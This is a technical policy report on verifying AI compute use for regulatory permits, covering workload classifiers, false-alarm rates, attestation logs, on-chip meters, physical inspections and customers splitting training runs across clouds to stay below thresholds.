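In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) raised accuracy above 95 per cent by using readings from the whole job instead of one minute of it. They divided each job into 100 or 1,000 intervals and gave the classifier the average or the spread of the readings in each. Because the method needs the complete record of a job, a cloud provider could use it to check a past declaration but not to stop a run in progress.

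Every labelled job in the dataset was a training job. The classifiers learned to tell one network from another, using data that included no deployed models or climate simulations. Ansari is therefore mistaken to describe the result as 95 per cent accuracy "in identifying AI training". The test may also have been easier than it looks, because of how the data were split. Jobs that used several accelerators produced several sets of readings, 19,481 in all, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided these at random between training and testing. Readings from one job could then be in both sets, which would let a classifier recognise the job instead of the type of network.

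Heim and colleagues also cautioned that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than a cloud's customers would use, and that the tests covered few kinds of hardware and few job sizes. They added that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed reliable classification of training, inference and non-AI work as an open research question.

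### Tests in 2026

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether GPU measurements can distinguish training from other work, as a permit would require. They collected 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and took nine standard measurements once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The runs included training, language models answering prompts, image generation, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their classifier used 30 seconds of readings at a time and separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It missed 1.1 per cent of training and mislabelled 3.06 per cent of other work as training. When they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy stayed above 99 per cent, so a cloud provider might not have to retrain the classifier for each new chip.

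Over five rounds, the pair also disguised training as other work and retrained the classifier to recognise the disguises. It learned to identify every kind of disguise in its training data. On other kinds, its accuracy still averaged above 90 per cent, but it caught fewer than half of the runs in the hardest case, in which the evader had studied the classifier. This is a real advance, because Ansari had written two months earlier that nobody had systematically tested classification against deliberate evasion.

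Disguised training was easier to detect on several chips than on one, because the evader also had to hide the traffic between chips. Rahman and Tajdari infer that evasion would not be worthwhile at frontier scale. They may be right, but their largest machines had eight accelerators, and there appears to be no published test on a cluster of thousands. In their tests, the customer also could not alter the readings, which is realistic for a managed training service but not for a bare-metal rental, where a customer could falsify them.

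A probe outside the chip would avoid that weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled it 10 million times a second. Using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief, sharp drop in the chip's power during the optimiser update, which mostly moves data instead of multiplying it.

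Gargiulo and Kulp arranged their training jobs so that every recording contained at least one complete update. A five-second recording of a large run with longer steps might not contain one, so such a run would need a longer recording. They also tried four ways of disguising training, testing each against a classifier that had seen only the other three. The classifier caught nearly all the disguised training in three cases, but only 48 to 88 per cent in the fourth until the researchers added a rule aimed at that disguise. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, a substantial delay for a developer in a hurry. Monitoring would be expensive for the regulator, because a frontier cluster has tens of thousands of chips and someone has to fit the probes and probably guard them.

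Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, explores the even harder case where neither the host computer nor the chip can be trusted. The method tracks shifts in computation timing and memory delays, which can show patterns in how heavily a chip is used.

### Rare jobs and false alarms

High accuracy does not mean that most alerts are correct. Suppose a cloud has 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that it must report. Its classifier has 95 per cent sensitivity, the share of reportable jobs it flags, and 95 per cent specificity, the share of other jobs it leaves alone. On average:

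- correct alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alerts: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

If 10 of 1,000 jobs are reportable and a classifier labels 95 per cent of each kind correctly, the cloud receives about 59 alerts, of which 9 or 10 are correct. About five out of six alerts flag a customer with nothing to report, because there are 99 ordinary jobs for every reportable one. Even a 5 per cent error rate among the ordinary jobs produces more alerts than the reportable jobs do.

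At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the same 1,000 jobs would produce about 40 alerts, of which about 10 would be correct. In their own data, 97 per cent of the classifier's "training" labels were correct. That share was higher because more than half of their runs were training, whereas only 1 per cent of the jobs in the example are reportable.

The easiest remedy is to use billing records to rule out small jobs first. If the bills show that 900 of the 1,000 jobs were too small to reach the reporting threshold, the cloud needs to classify only the other 100, which include all 10 reportable ones. With the original 95 per cent classifier, it would then expect 14 alerts, two-thirds of them correct. This filter could miss a job that a customer has split across several clouds. The cloud can also adjust how readily the classifier raises an alert. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept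 more false alarms in order to miss fewer runs, and a cloud to prefer fewer accusations against its customers.

A 3.06 per cent error rate on 30-second readings would produce about 88 false "training" labels a day for a machine that never trains anything. A cloud provider would therefore judge a job on its readings over hours or days. Averaging removes scattered errors, but it won't help with an unusual service that looks like training all day.

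When a cloud provider counts training against a permit, rather than just looking for unreported runs, every misclassified operation affects the total. Suppose a developer used 2 × 10^25 operations for training and 8 × 10^25 for deployment in the same period. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates applied evenly to all of this work, the provider would wrongly add about 0.24 × 10^25 operations of deployment to the training total and leave out 0.02 × 10^25 of training. It would then count about 11 per cent more training against the permit than the developer had done. Even a good classifier is inaccurate in this way when a permit covers the smaller of the two uses.

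### Development work that looks like deployment

These calculations assume that every job is clearly one thing or the other. Two common methods of developing models break that assumption.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the attempts takes only forward passes, just as answering users does. In 2024 Heim and colleagues treated reinforcement learning as one way to refine a trained model with a smaller dataset. In *Position* (2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind staff, Goemans, Altman and colleagues write that reasoning models and synthetic data have made the work after pre-training need more and more resources since late 2024. A classifier that was right to treat this stage as minor in 2024 could now misclassify a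 large part of a developer's compute.

In reinforcement learning, a developer can generate the model's attempts on one group of machines and update its parameters on another. The first group would then look much like a service, though it might have few outside users and receive new parameters from the second group at intervals. A cloud provider that could see both groups might therefore be able to link them. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among their ordinary training jobs, so their accuracy figures do not show how well such detection would work.

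Synthetic data generation is even harder to classify. It changes no parameters, and the chips do the same work they would do for a paying customer. It differs only in how the output is used afterwards, perhaps months later and on another company's machines. Power and traffic readings cannot reveal that use, so the cloud provider has to rely on the developer's declaration.

The effect on a permit can be large. Imagine a developer that uses 2 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 0.5 × 10^25 for synthetic data, with three-quarters of the reinforcement learning spent on writing attempts:

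| Method of counting | Training total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Work that physically looks like training | 2.25 × 10^25 |
| Pre-training and all reinforcement learning | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 3.5 × 10^25 |

The second row resembles the definition in California and New York, if their reference to reinforcement learning includes the attempts, and the third row resembles the European one. A cloud with a perfect classifier of physical activity would report the first row. A permit could avoid the problem by covering compute for any purpose, but it would also restrict the service a developer offers to the public.

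### Measuring deployment

Some researchers want regulators to monitor deployment for its own sake. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that the European, American and British compute thresholds he surveyed do not cover inference, although a model can often do better when it uses more compute for each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite a case in which such a technique let a 4-billion-parameter model match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, includes inference compute among the inputs regulators could monitor if progress comes to depend less on pre-training.

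A meter for deployment could count accelerator-hours or tokens. The cloud already has accelerator-hours, and can collect them without knowing anything about the model. But a service keeps machines ready for busy periods, and its chips often work far below their peak rate, so the hours say more about reserved capacity than about output. Tokens measure output more directly. At about two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 400 billion parameters that processes a trillion tokens a day performs:

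2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 operations

In 60 days that comes to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of the imagined permit if it covered deployment. The same daily output would need about 23,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation and about 187,000 at 5 per cent. More efficient software would therefore use up less of a permit measured in accelerator-hours, but would make no difference to one measured in tokens.

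However, tokens are a poor common unit across models. A token from a 4-billion-parameter model takes about a hundredth as much compute as one from the 400-billion-parameter model, and developers divide text into tokens differently. The meter needs the number of active parameters to convert tokens into operations, and many developers keep that number secret.

Whether a cloud provider can count tokens depends on what it sells. A provider that offers a model as a ready-made service processes each request and typically charges by the token. If it only rents out machines, it can measure hours and traffic, but the customer's software counts the tokens. Heim and colleagues excluded ready-made model services from their definition of a compute provider because the customers of such services don't control the hardware. Their scheme would need extending before it could meter deployment through these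 services.

Many customers usually share one copy of a model. The serving software groups their requests and processes them together, so an accelerator-hour has no single user. The cloud could divide each hour among customers in proportion to their tokens, but a long document and a short question put different loads on the chip. The total is enough if the company that offers the service holds the permit, but the cloud would have to divide the hours if each business customer needed its own.

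One company may develop and release a model, a second may serve it to the public, and a third may own the machines. Ansari points out that the developer, the company that deploys a model and the person who queries it are generally different parties. The cloud provider has records of accelerator-hours, the serving company has records of tokens, and the developer may have no records at all. Unless the rules name one of these companies as the permit holder, the regulator could charge the same work twice or not at all.

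### Would large inference use stand out?

Cloud providers could also look for customers with unusually large inference use, since some dangerous tasks may need a lot of it. Goemans and colleagues give the example of searching for security flaws in software, where extra computing may bring better results. A provider might notice the surge and investigate. But Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would need enough computing to stand out from ordinary business use, or that it would still need that much as methods improve.

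Some arithmetic supports the doubt. A model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^18 operations to process a billion tokens, which is less than six hours' work for one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation. No cloud provider would notice it among thousands of customers doing the same. The doubt matters less for a permit that covers total deployment compute, because the provider then has to measure a known company's use, whether or not that use is unusual.

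To learn what the computing is for, a cloud provider would have to inspect some content. Goemans and colleagues suggest that it might examine selected records only when a surge coincides with a sign of dangerous content and doesn't fit the known business of a verified customer. For customers who rent hardware and run their own models, even this might depend on advances in confidential computing, which protects data from the machine's operator while it is in use. Goemans and colleagues also question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Google DeepMind's parent company sells cloud services and so has a stake in the answer, but Ansari, who works at a university, raises a similar legal concern. He argues that checks on a training customer concern one large contract, while checks on deployment involve huge numbers of small requests, many generated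 by software, and that records of individual queries reveal far more about the people who make them.

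## What a signed attestation log can prove

The cloud provider writes the file that gives a regulator the count of operations and the job's label. If the provider signs the file, the regulator can tell who sent it and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the figures are true. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about its identity and the software it has loaded, addresses part of this problem. It lets a customer check a rented machine remotely. A provider could collect such statements in an attestation log, a series of signed records of who used which hardware, in what state and for how long.

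### How an accelerator attests

Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* defines attestation as an automatic check that a device is genuine and that its hardware and software are in the expected state. The check depends on a secret inside the chip. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 at the factory. The chip signs messages with the private half of such a key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public half.

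A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, sets out a user's understanding of the sequence for the H100's generation. Combined with Nvidia's own manuals, it gives these steps:

1. At start-up, the chip runs its firmware, the low-level software built into the device, only if the firmware carries a valid signature. This is called secure boot.
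2. The chip measures its software. A measurement is a hash, a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. On one of its network processors, Nvidia uses one hash for the hardware configuration and the first replaceable piece of firmware, and another for the firmware that runs afterwards.
3. The verifier, here the regulator or its agent, sends the chip a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
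4. A processor on the chip returns a report containing the measurements and the nonce, signed with the chip's private key.
5. The verifier traces the chip's certificate back to Nvidia, checks that Nvidia has not revoked it, and uses it to check the signature.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which Nvidia's *TPM Reference Measurements* explains that the company publishes for each software and firmware release.

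The nonce shows that the report is new. Without it, the cloud provider could save a good report on Monday, change the software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything the verifier gets back, including the chip's model and unique identifier, its driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot was on, whether debugging was off, and whether the nonce and the measurements matched. The list has no field for operations, hours of use, customer or purpose, so an H100 that had been idle for an hour would return the same results as one that had spent the hour training a model. The measurements cover Nvidia's driver and firmware but not the program the customer runs on them.

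Neither a failed check nor a missing result proves tampering. Some chips of the H100's generation can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working, but Nvidia warns that with older drivers the repaired chips may fail attestation. Intel's service for checking a server's main processor and its Nvidia GPUs together forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's verification service. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no result at all. A regulator would therefore need a rule for gaps in the log, and would depend on a chip maker's servers to avoid those gaps.

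Large clusters are also harder to attest. The imagined rental of 16,384 H100s would fill 2,048 machines with eight chips each. Nvidia's *Attestation Examples* covers multi-GPU machines from both the H100's generation and its successor, Blackwell. Ansari's statement in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs on several chips, which relied on a 2025 report, is therefore out of date. For Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system, *Confidential AI Solutions* claims protection across a whole rack. Yet an Nvidia talk listed in the programme of CC Summit (2026), a confidential-computing conference, still called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system, and frontier clusters contain hundreds of racks.

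A regulator could attest all 2,048 machines one by one without learning whether they worked on the same job. Nvidia's switches and network cards can also attest, which helps establish what equipment was present. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between components to verify which chips were connected, though they treat this as a subject for research.

### Making alterations visible

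Suppose the cloud writes one record per machine per hour. A 60-day rental of 2,048 machines then produces about 2.9 million records. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the one before it:

hash of record n = H(contents of record n, hash of record n − 1)

Each record in the log stores a hash of the record before it. If someone deletes record 500 or edits a counter reading in it, the hash stored in record 501 no longer matches. To hide the change, the cloud provider would have to rewrite record 501, then 502, and so on to the end of the log. A provider that held the only copy could do this quickly with a short program.

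The cloud provider has to send the log's latest hash to outside witnesses at regular intervals. The hash is only a few dozen bytes long and does not expose the records. If the regulator, the developer and an auditor all hold the hash from noon on 3 March, the provider cannot alter an earlier record without contradicting their copies. The witnesses also need to compare hashes with each other, because otherwise the provider could show one log to the regulator and a different one to the developer.

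To confirm one old record in a long chain, an auditor has to recompute all the later ones, which is slow. A Merkle tree avoids this. The cloud provider hashes every record, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. To show that a record is among the 2.9 million, the provider supplies that record and the 22 hashes needed to recalculate the root, about a kilobyte of data. The auditor can check it without seeing other customers' records. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this type to expose website certificates that an authority should not have issued.

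*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that signs records of training jobs. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and training settings. The platform runs the job, records hashes during it and signs the resulting documents. A verifier can later check that the documents and the trained model are the ones the platform recorded. The platform manages the prototype's single signing key, and whoever controls that key can sign a false record. This is a serious weakness if the platform's owner has a stake in the figures.

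A hash chain or tree protects a record only after the cloud provider commits to it. The log preserves any error in the original counter reading, and a job that was never logged leaves no break in the chain.

### A sample record

The record below covers one eight-chip machine for one hour of the imagined rental. Its names and values are illustrative.

| Field | Entry | What supports it today |
|---|---|---|
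| Permit | TC-0417, for 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training | The cloud's word |
| Customer | Example Labs Ltd | The cloud's word, after its identity checks |
| Chips | Eight H100s, each with its identifier | Hardware attestation |
| Driver and firmware | Versions and hashes, all matching the reference values | Hardware attestation |
| Chip state | Secure boot on, debugging off | Hardware attestation |
| Challenges | Two nonces from the regulator, at 14:00 and 15:00 | Hardware attestation |
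| Period of use | 14:00 to 15:00 on 3 March | The cloud's word, with attested replies at each end |
| Counter readings | Tensor activity 50 per cent, average clock 1,464 MHz | The cloud's monitoring software |
| Number format | 16-bit | The developer's word |
| Operations | 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP | A calculation from the entries above |
| Purpose | Training | The developer's word, compared with the cloud's classifier |
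| Previous record | Hash of the 13:00 record | Anyone with a copy of the log |
| Signature | Made with the cloud's key | Shows who signed, not whether the entries are true |

The operations figure comes from the formula for compute accounting:

8 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.50 × (1,464 ÷ 1,830) × 3,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP

Attestation supports only two inputs to this calculation, the number and model of the chips. Those two entries are consistent with any total from zero to 5.7 × 10^19 operations in the hour, the most the machine could perform at its peak 8-bit rate. The chip's signature does not cover the total claimed in the record, which is a fifth of that maximum.

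The log also does not fully establish the period of use, because it records only what was running at each check. Replies at 14:00 and 15:00 show that the right chips were running the right driver at those times, but not what was running at 14:30. A cloud provider that knew the schedule could change the software between checks, so a regulator would do better to send its challenges at random times.

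### Attesting the meter

Clouds might be able to close part of this gap with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor designed to hide code and data from the machine's operator and to attest to what it runs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the purpose as protecting the confidentiality and integrity of data during use, so that customers can run sensitive work on a public cloud. A TEE could also protect a meter, although honest metering was not the goal. Ansari notes that Intel's TDX can isolate an entire virtual machine. If the cloud ran its metering program inside such a virtual machine, the attestation would include a measurement of that program, and the regulator could confirm that the approved version had produced and signed the readings.

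*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for billing users of language models. The provider signs a receipt for each request, and both the provider and the party that passed on the request keep a copy. An auditor checks the signature and checks that the quantities on the receipt match what the system executed. In one version, a measured program inside a TEE enforces these rules. The other version relies on mathematical proofs, and the provider must commit to the record before receiving the auditor's challenge, so it cannot tailor the record to that challenge.

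A training meter built this way would still depend on the GPU's counters and on the developer's account of the number format. Detailed activity readings can also reveal information about the protected work, so a chip in confidential mode may restrict them. The regulator would need to find out which readings remained available. Ansari lists a proof that training compute stayed below a threshold among the claims TEEs might eventually support, but he rates the technology as still needing research and development before regulators could rely on it for AI accelerators.

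### Meters built into the chip

With an on-chip meter, the chip's signature would cover the count itself. The RAND analysis that Ansari cites lists H100 counters for operations, memory accesses, power and transfers between chips, but the chip has no way to protect those counts from the operator or sign them.

The number of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active would be a good starting point. An H100 performs 540,672 operations per active cycle in 16-bit arithmetic. A chip that ran at 40 per cent utilisation for 60 days would record about 3.8 × 10^15 active cycles, or 2.05 × 10^21 operations, and 16,384 such chips would together perform the 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP of the imagined rental. The meter would have to keep a separate count for each number format. Energy use would provide a rough cross-check. Records of data transfer would show which chips had worked together, and so which counts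 belonged to the same training run.

A secure meter needs supporting components, and those O'Gara and colleagues list for this type of mechanism include counters that can only increase, protected memory, a clock, tamper-proofing and a secure power source. Without a counter that only increases, for example, an operator could hide a day's work by restoring the previous day's lower total.

One proposed design, by James Petrie and described by Ansari, puts the meter on the chip itself. About 10,000 small security blocks would be scattered across the chip, each tracking an allowance that falls with every authorised computation. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them together would use about 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each block would be exposed on the chip's surface, and no single protected boundary would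 enclose them all.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside a single tamper-proof enclosure. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could count operations and sign the results. Guarantee processors in different enclosures would exchange authenticated messages and combine their records into a single claim about a job spread over thousands of chips. The designs would be open source so governments that distrust each other could inspect them.

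One proposed claim is that "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP". This would show that the model is below a training threshold without revealing the exact amount of compute used. For a tradable allowance, the guarantee processor would have to disclose the total or a rounded figure.

None of this exists as a finished product. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms and rated their technological readiness low. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may need weaker security and simpler rules. Ansari adds that nobody has published an answer to how much the guarantee processor would slow down the AI chip. He suggests adapting today's counters for domestic rules, where clouds are likely to cooperate, and developing sealed designs for treaties between rivals. A meter inside new chips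 would also not measure the millions of accelerators already in data centres.

### Receipts for training and deployment

Even a perfect count of operations leaves the purpose open. A receipt for a workload would tie the count to a particular job.

For training, Ansari describes proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves a copy of the model's parameters at intervals and records the data used between copies. A verifier picks a stretch of the run, repeats the training from one saved copy and checks that the result matches the next copy. In Yonadav Shavit's version, the chip's firmware stores hashes of the saved copies and inspectors collect the hashes from a sample of chips, which links the developer's account to actual hardware. A successful check would show that the stretch was training, and the verifier could tell from the rerun roughly how much compute it took.

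Reruns use a lot of compute. Repeating 1 per cent of a run of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP takes 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times the European Union's lower threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models. The verifier also needs the developer's data and parameters. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that need, because they can establish that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. However, Ansari reports that Shavit considers them too inefficient at this scale and proposes a neutral cluster that both sides trust. The protocols remain at the research stage.

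For deployment, Ansari examines a certificate that would bind each model output to its input, the model's parameters and the state of the TEE that ran it. He found no vendor that offers one. The closest products are signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to a model's intermediate reasoning, which do not certify the whole process from input to output. An output certificate would identify the model that produced the output, but the provider would need to add a token count or a counter reading before anyone could deduct the output's compute from a permit.

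### When the operator is the party under inspection

Academic researchers with physical access to servers have broken the protections of TEEs. Ansari treats the history of SGX, an older Intel technology in which researchers repeatedly found vulnerabilities, as a warning that these protections are hard to get right. The risk may be tolerable for an ordinary cloud customer, because the provider guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose. But in a permit system, the machine's operator may have a reason to cheat, and it has years of private access to the hardware and can hire specialists. The risk is highest where an AI developer runs its own data centre.

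An operator that extracted a signing key could produce false records that passed every check described so far. If the cloud signed the whole log with one key, that key would be enough to falsify any count in it. If each chip signed its own count, an operator that wanted to hide a tenth of the imagined rental's operations would have to falsify all the records of about 1,600 chips, or some of the records of many more.

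Ansari recommends that regulators require tamper evidence rather than hardware that nobody can break. Under this standard, which he associates with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), interference may be possible but is likely to leave traces that an inspector can find.

That standard requires physical inspection. Avellar and Grunewald describe inspections in which officials check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against export records. Labels alone are weak evidence. A 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro alleges that the conspirators shipped the real machines to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with the original serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether equipment works and, as a stronger check, asking a powered-on chip to attest. Attestation would expose a replica, which cannot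 sign a fresh challenge, but inspectors would still need to check whether someone has opened the chip's casing, because a signature cannot show that.

If an operator had tampered with 1 per cent of the 16,384 chips, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, provided the tampering was recognisable. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that officials demand the return of randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. They intend this as a check on location, but a laboratory could also examine the chips for tampering. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace some chips routinely. A study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year.

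Seals and cameras can cover the time between visits. The IAEA keeps surveillance cameras in containers that reveal tampering. Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure around the chip to automatically wipe the signing key when it detects an intrusion and, if the rules require it, permanently disable the chip.

People who design treaties do not expect on-chip checks to be enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements on AI. The four that include on-chip verification also include resident or visiting inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements from outside the chip. Three of those four also include reruns of declared workloads.

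Once someone discovers a compromised key, the manufacturer can revoke it, and Nvidia's attestation results already report whether it has revoked a certificate and why. But revocation may leave earlier false records in place. *Aegon* (2026) proposes using hardware keys in Android phones to record AI systems' access to web content. After Google revokes a phone's key, new receipts from that phone fail, but receipts that a verifier has already accepted stay valid. A permit regulator could not safely copy that rule. If an operator extracted a key in March and Nvidia revoked it in June, the records signed with that key in between would have passed verification and might all be false, so the regulator would have to reopen them.

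### The Nvidia and G42 schemes

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that would let data-centre operators monitor their GPUs. The operator installs a program, called an agent, that sends readings such as power use and utilisation to an Nvidia service, and views the results on a dashboard. Nvidia said that the agent could read data but not change a chip's settings, and that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

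The service is now generally available, free of charge, as Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia says it includes attestation. Each chip signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, Nvidia's verification service compares them with reference values, and the operator gets a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. The agent also collects utilisation data, but Nvidia describes chip signatures only for the integrity check. The utilisation figure, which is the useful one for a permit, would therefore still come from software on the operator's machine.

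The service can also attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Operators can enrol H100s for monitoring but have to use Nvidia's separate tools to attest them. Enrolment is voluntary and the reports go to the operator, so a regulator would need a legal rule requiring operators to enrol every chip and share the results. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is also developing a location check, which estimates a chip's position from the time its replies take to reach Nvidia's servers. That could help enforce a licence for capacity in a particular country, though it would not measure how much computing the chip does.

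G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that buys advanced American chips under export licences, announced in February 2026 that it intends to develop an "assurance compute framework". The framework would give the authorities a continuous view of where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It would operate within G42's existing secure environment, which has access controls, staff screening and logging. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the plan was a voluntary pilot that could give American policymakers "total transparency" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

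G42's plan is closer to metering than Nvidia's service, because G42 also wants to use cryptography to track compute utilisation across its regulated clusters. If it does, it could produce one of the first signed records of compute use made for a foreign government. But G42 has not published who would sign the readings, which counters they would come from or when tracking would begin. It promises "token-level tracking" without explaining whether a token is a piece of text that a model processes or a digital credential.

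## Compute that one cloud's records miss

A cloud's signed log can be accurate in every entry and still omit much of a developer's compute. The developer may rent through another company, use a second cloud or run its own machines, and the cloud may leave some hours out of the log. To fill these gaps, a regulator needs records from outside the first cloud, such as company registers, other providers' totals, lists of installed chips and electricity readings.

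### One customer under several names

Suppose Example Labs, which holds a permit for 5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a cluster rented in its own name. A subsidiary uses 1.5 × 10^25 on the same cloud, and Example Labs uses another 2.5 × 10^25 there through a reseller. The cloud's accounts list three customers, each under the permit's limit, but together they have used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for one developer.

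Chains like this are normal. *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, notes that Microsoft obtains some capacity from "neoclouds" and rents it to its own customers. Neoclouds are smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. A neocloud's records would name Microsoft as the customer, and Microsoft's would name the developer. A regulator that added the two sets of records together would count the same hours twice, so each provider would have to report which hours it had bought from another.

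The standard remedy is a know-your-customer check, which establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed such checks for clouds with enough AI chips to exceed a compute threshold. These clouds would have to identify each customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and report customers who fit a high-risk profile set by the government. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also require clouds to log all use under a unique identity for each user and to let regulators inspect the identity records alongside the usage logs.

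The United States began to build a similar system under Executive Order 14110, since revoked. American clouds were to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. These duties did not cover American developers using American clouds, so Heim and colleagues recommended extending them to domestic customers working at frontier scale.

Avellar and Grunewald say a thorough check would collect a customer's registration number, parent companies and subsidiaries, shareholding percentages, directors, intended use and the location of the machines. Software would then screen the names against sanctions lists and search corporate filings for hidden links. They wrote the list for chip exporters, but a cloud could ask for the same information. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium, since software with incomplete or old data can miss a complex ownership structure.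 They also see it as a check before the sale rather than continuous monitoring. A cloud has an advantage over an exporter because it can repeat the check whenever the customer renews or enlarges a rental.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited auditors review companies' KYC work, and that software compare filed reports with licence and shipment records to find large customers with no report. A cloud's billing list could also help find them. The reporting threshold would have to apply to a whole corporate group, because a customer with ten accounts might stay below it in each.

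Even when the regulator knows who owns each company, it needs rules for whose use to combine. If Example Labs owned 40 per cent of a joint venture, the permit rules would have to say whether the venture's compute counted in full, in part or not at all. For resellers, the rules could require tracing use to the final customer, which is also an issue under the US remote access rule of November 2026. One simple arrangement would be to attach the permit number to every large rental and pass it along through any resellers, so the regulator could add up use by permit instead of by company name.

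A permit number would help honest companies keep accurate totals, but it would not expose a front company that rents computing for someone else. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, so that a small biology laboratory with a huge cluster would attract attention. They expect this to fail against a sophisticated buyer, who could set up or acquire a company whose business plausibly needs the computing.

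### One training run on several clouds

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Someone with $12,000 can avoid a report by making three deposits of $4,000 at different banks, a practice called structuring. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls it "compute structuring" when an AI developer divides a training run among several clouds to stay below a threshold.

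Suppose three clouds each supply about 13,000 H100s for 90 days, and the chips run at 40 per cent utilisation. Each cloud correctly records 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 40 per cent of the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. The total is:

3 × (4 × 10^25) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

If the three clusters trained one model, the run was above the threshold, but each cloud's log shows usage well below it. More accurate counters would not fix this. A single cloud can also miss a large run if it reports monthly and restarts its count each month, because a long run then looks like several small ones. The provider can fix that problem without data from other clouds by keeping a running total across months.

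To detect a run split across several clouds, the regulator could ask for reports well below the threshold. According to Ansari, the 2023 KYC scheme would have each provider track a customer's accumulated chip-hours, without looking at code or data, and set warnings at fractions of the regulatory limit. With a warning at 25 per cent, all three clouds in the example would report the customer after about 56 of the 90 days. The regulator could then add up their figures before the run ended.

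Rate-based reporting could work sooner, because a cloud notifies the regulator when it assigns a customer a cluster above a certain speed, before the customer has performed any operations. Each of the three clusters has a 16-bit peak of about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Two of the proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require a licence for clusters above a set speed, 10^17 FLOP/s in one and 10^18 in the other. Either limit would have caught all three clusters on the first day. The revoked American order set its limit at 10^20 FLOP/s, which the three clusters would not have reached even together.

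The lower limits would create more work, because a cluster of about 1,000 H100s reaches 10^18 FLOP/s and many companies that rent one will never train a frontier model. A rate report also gives only capacity, so the regulator would mainly use it to decide which customers' totals to start adding up.

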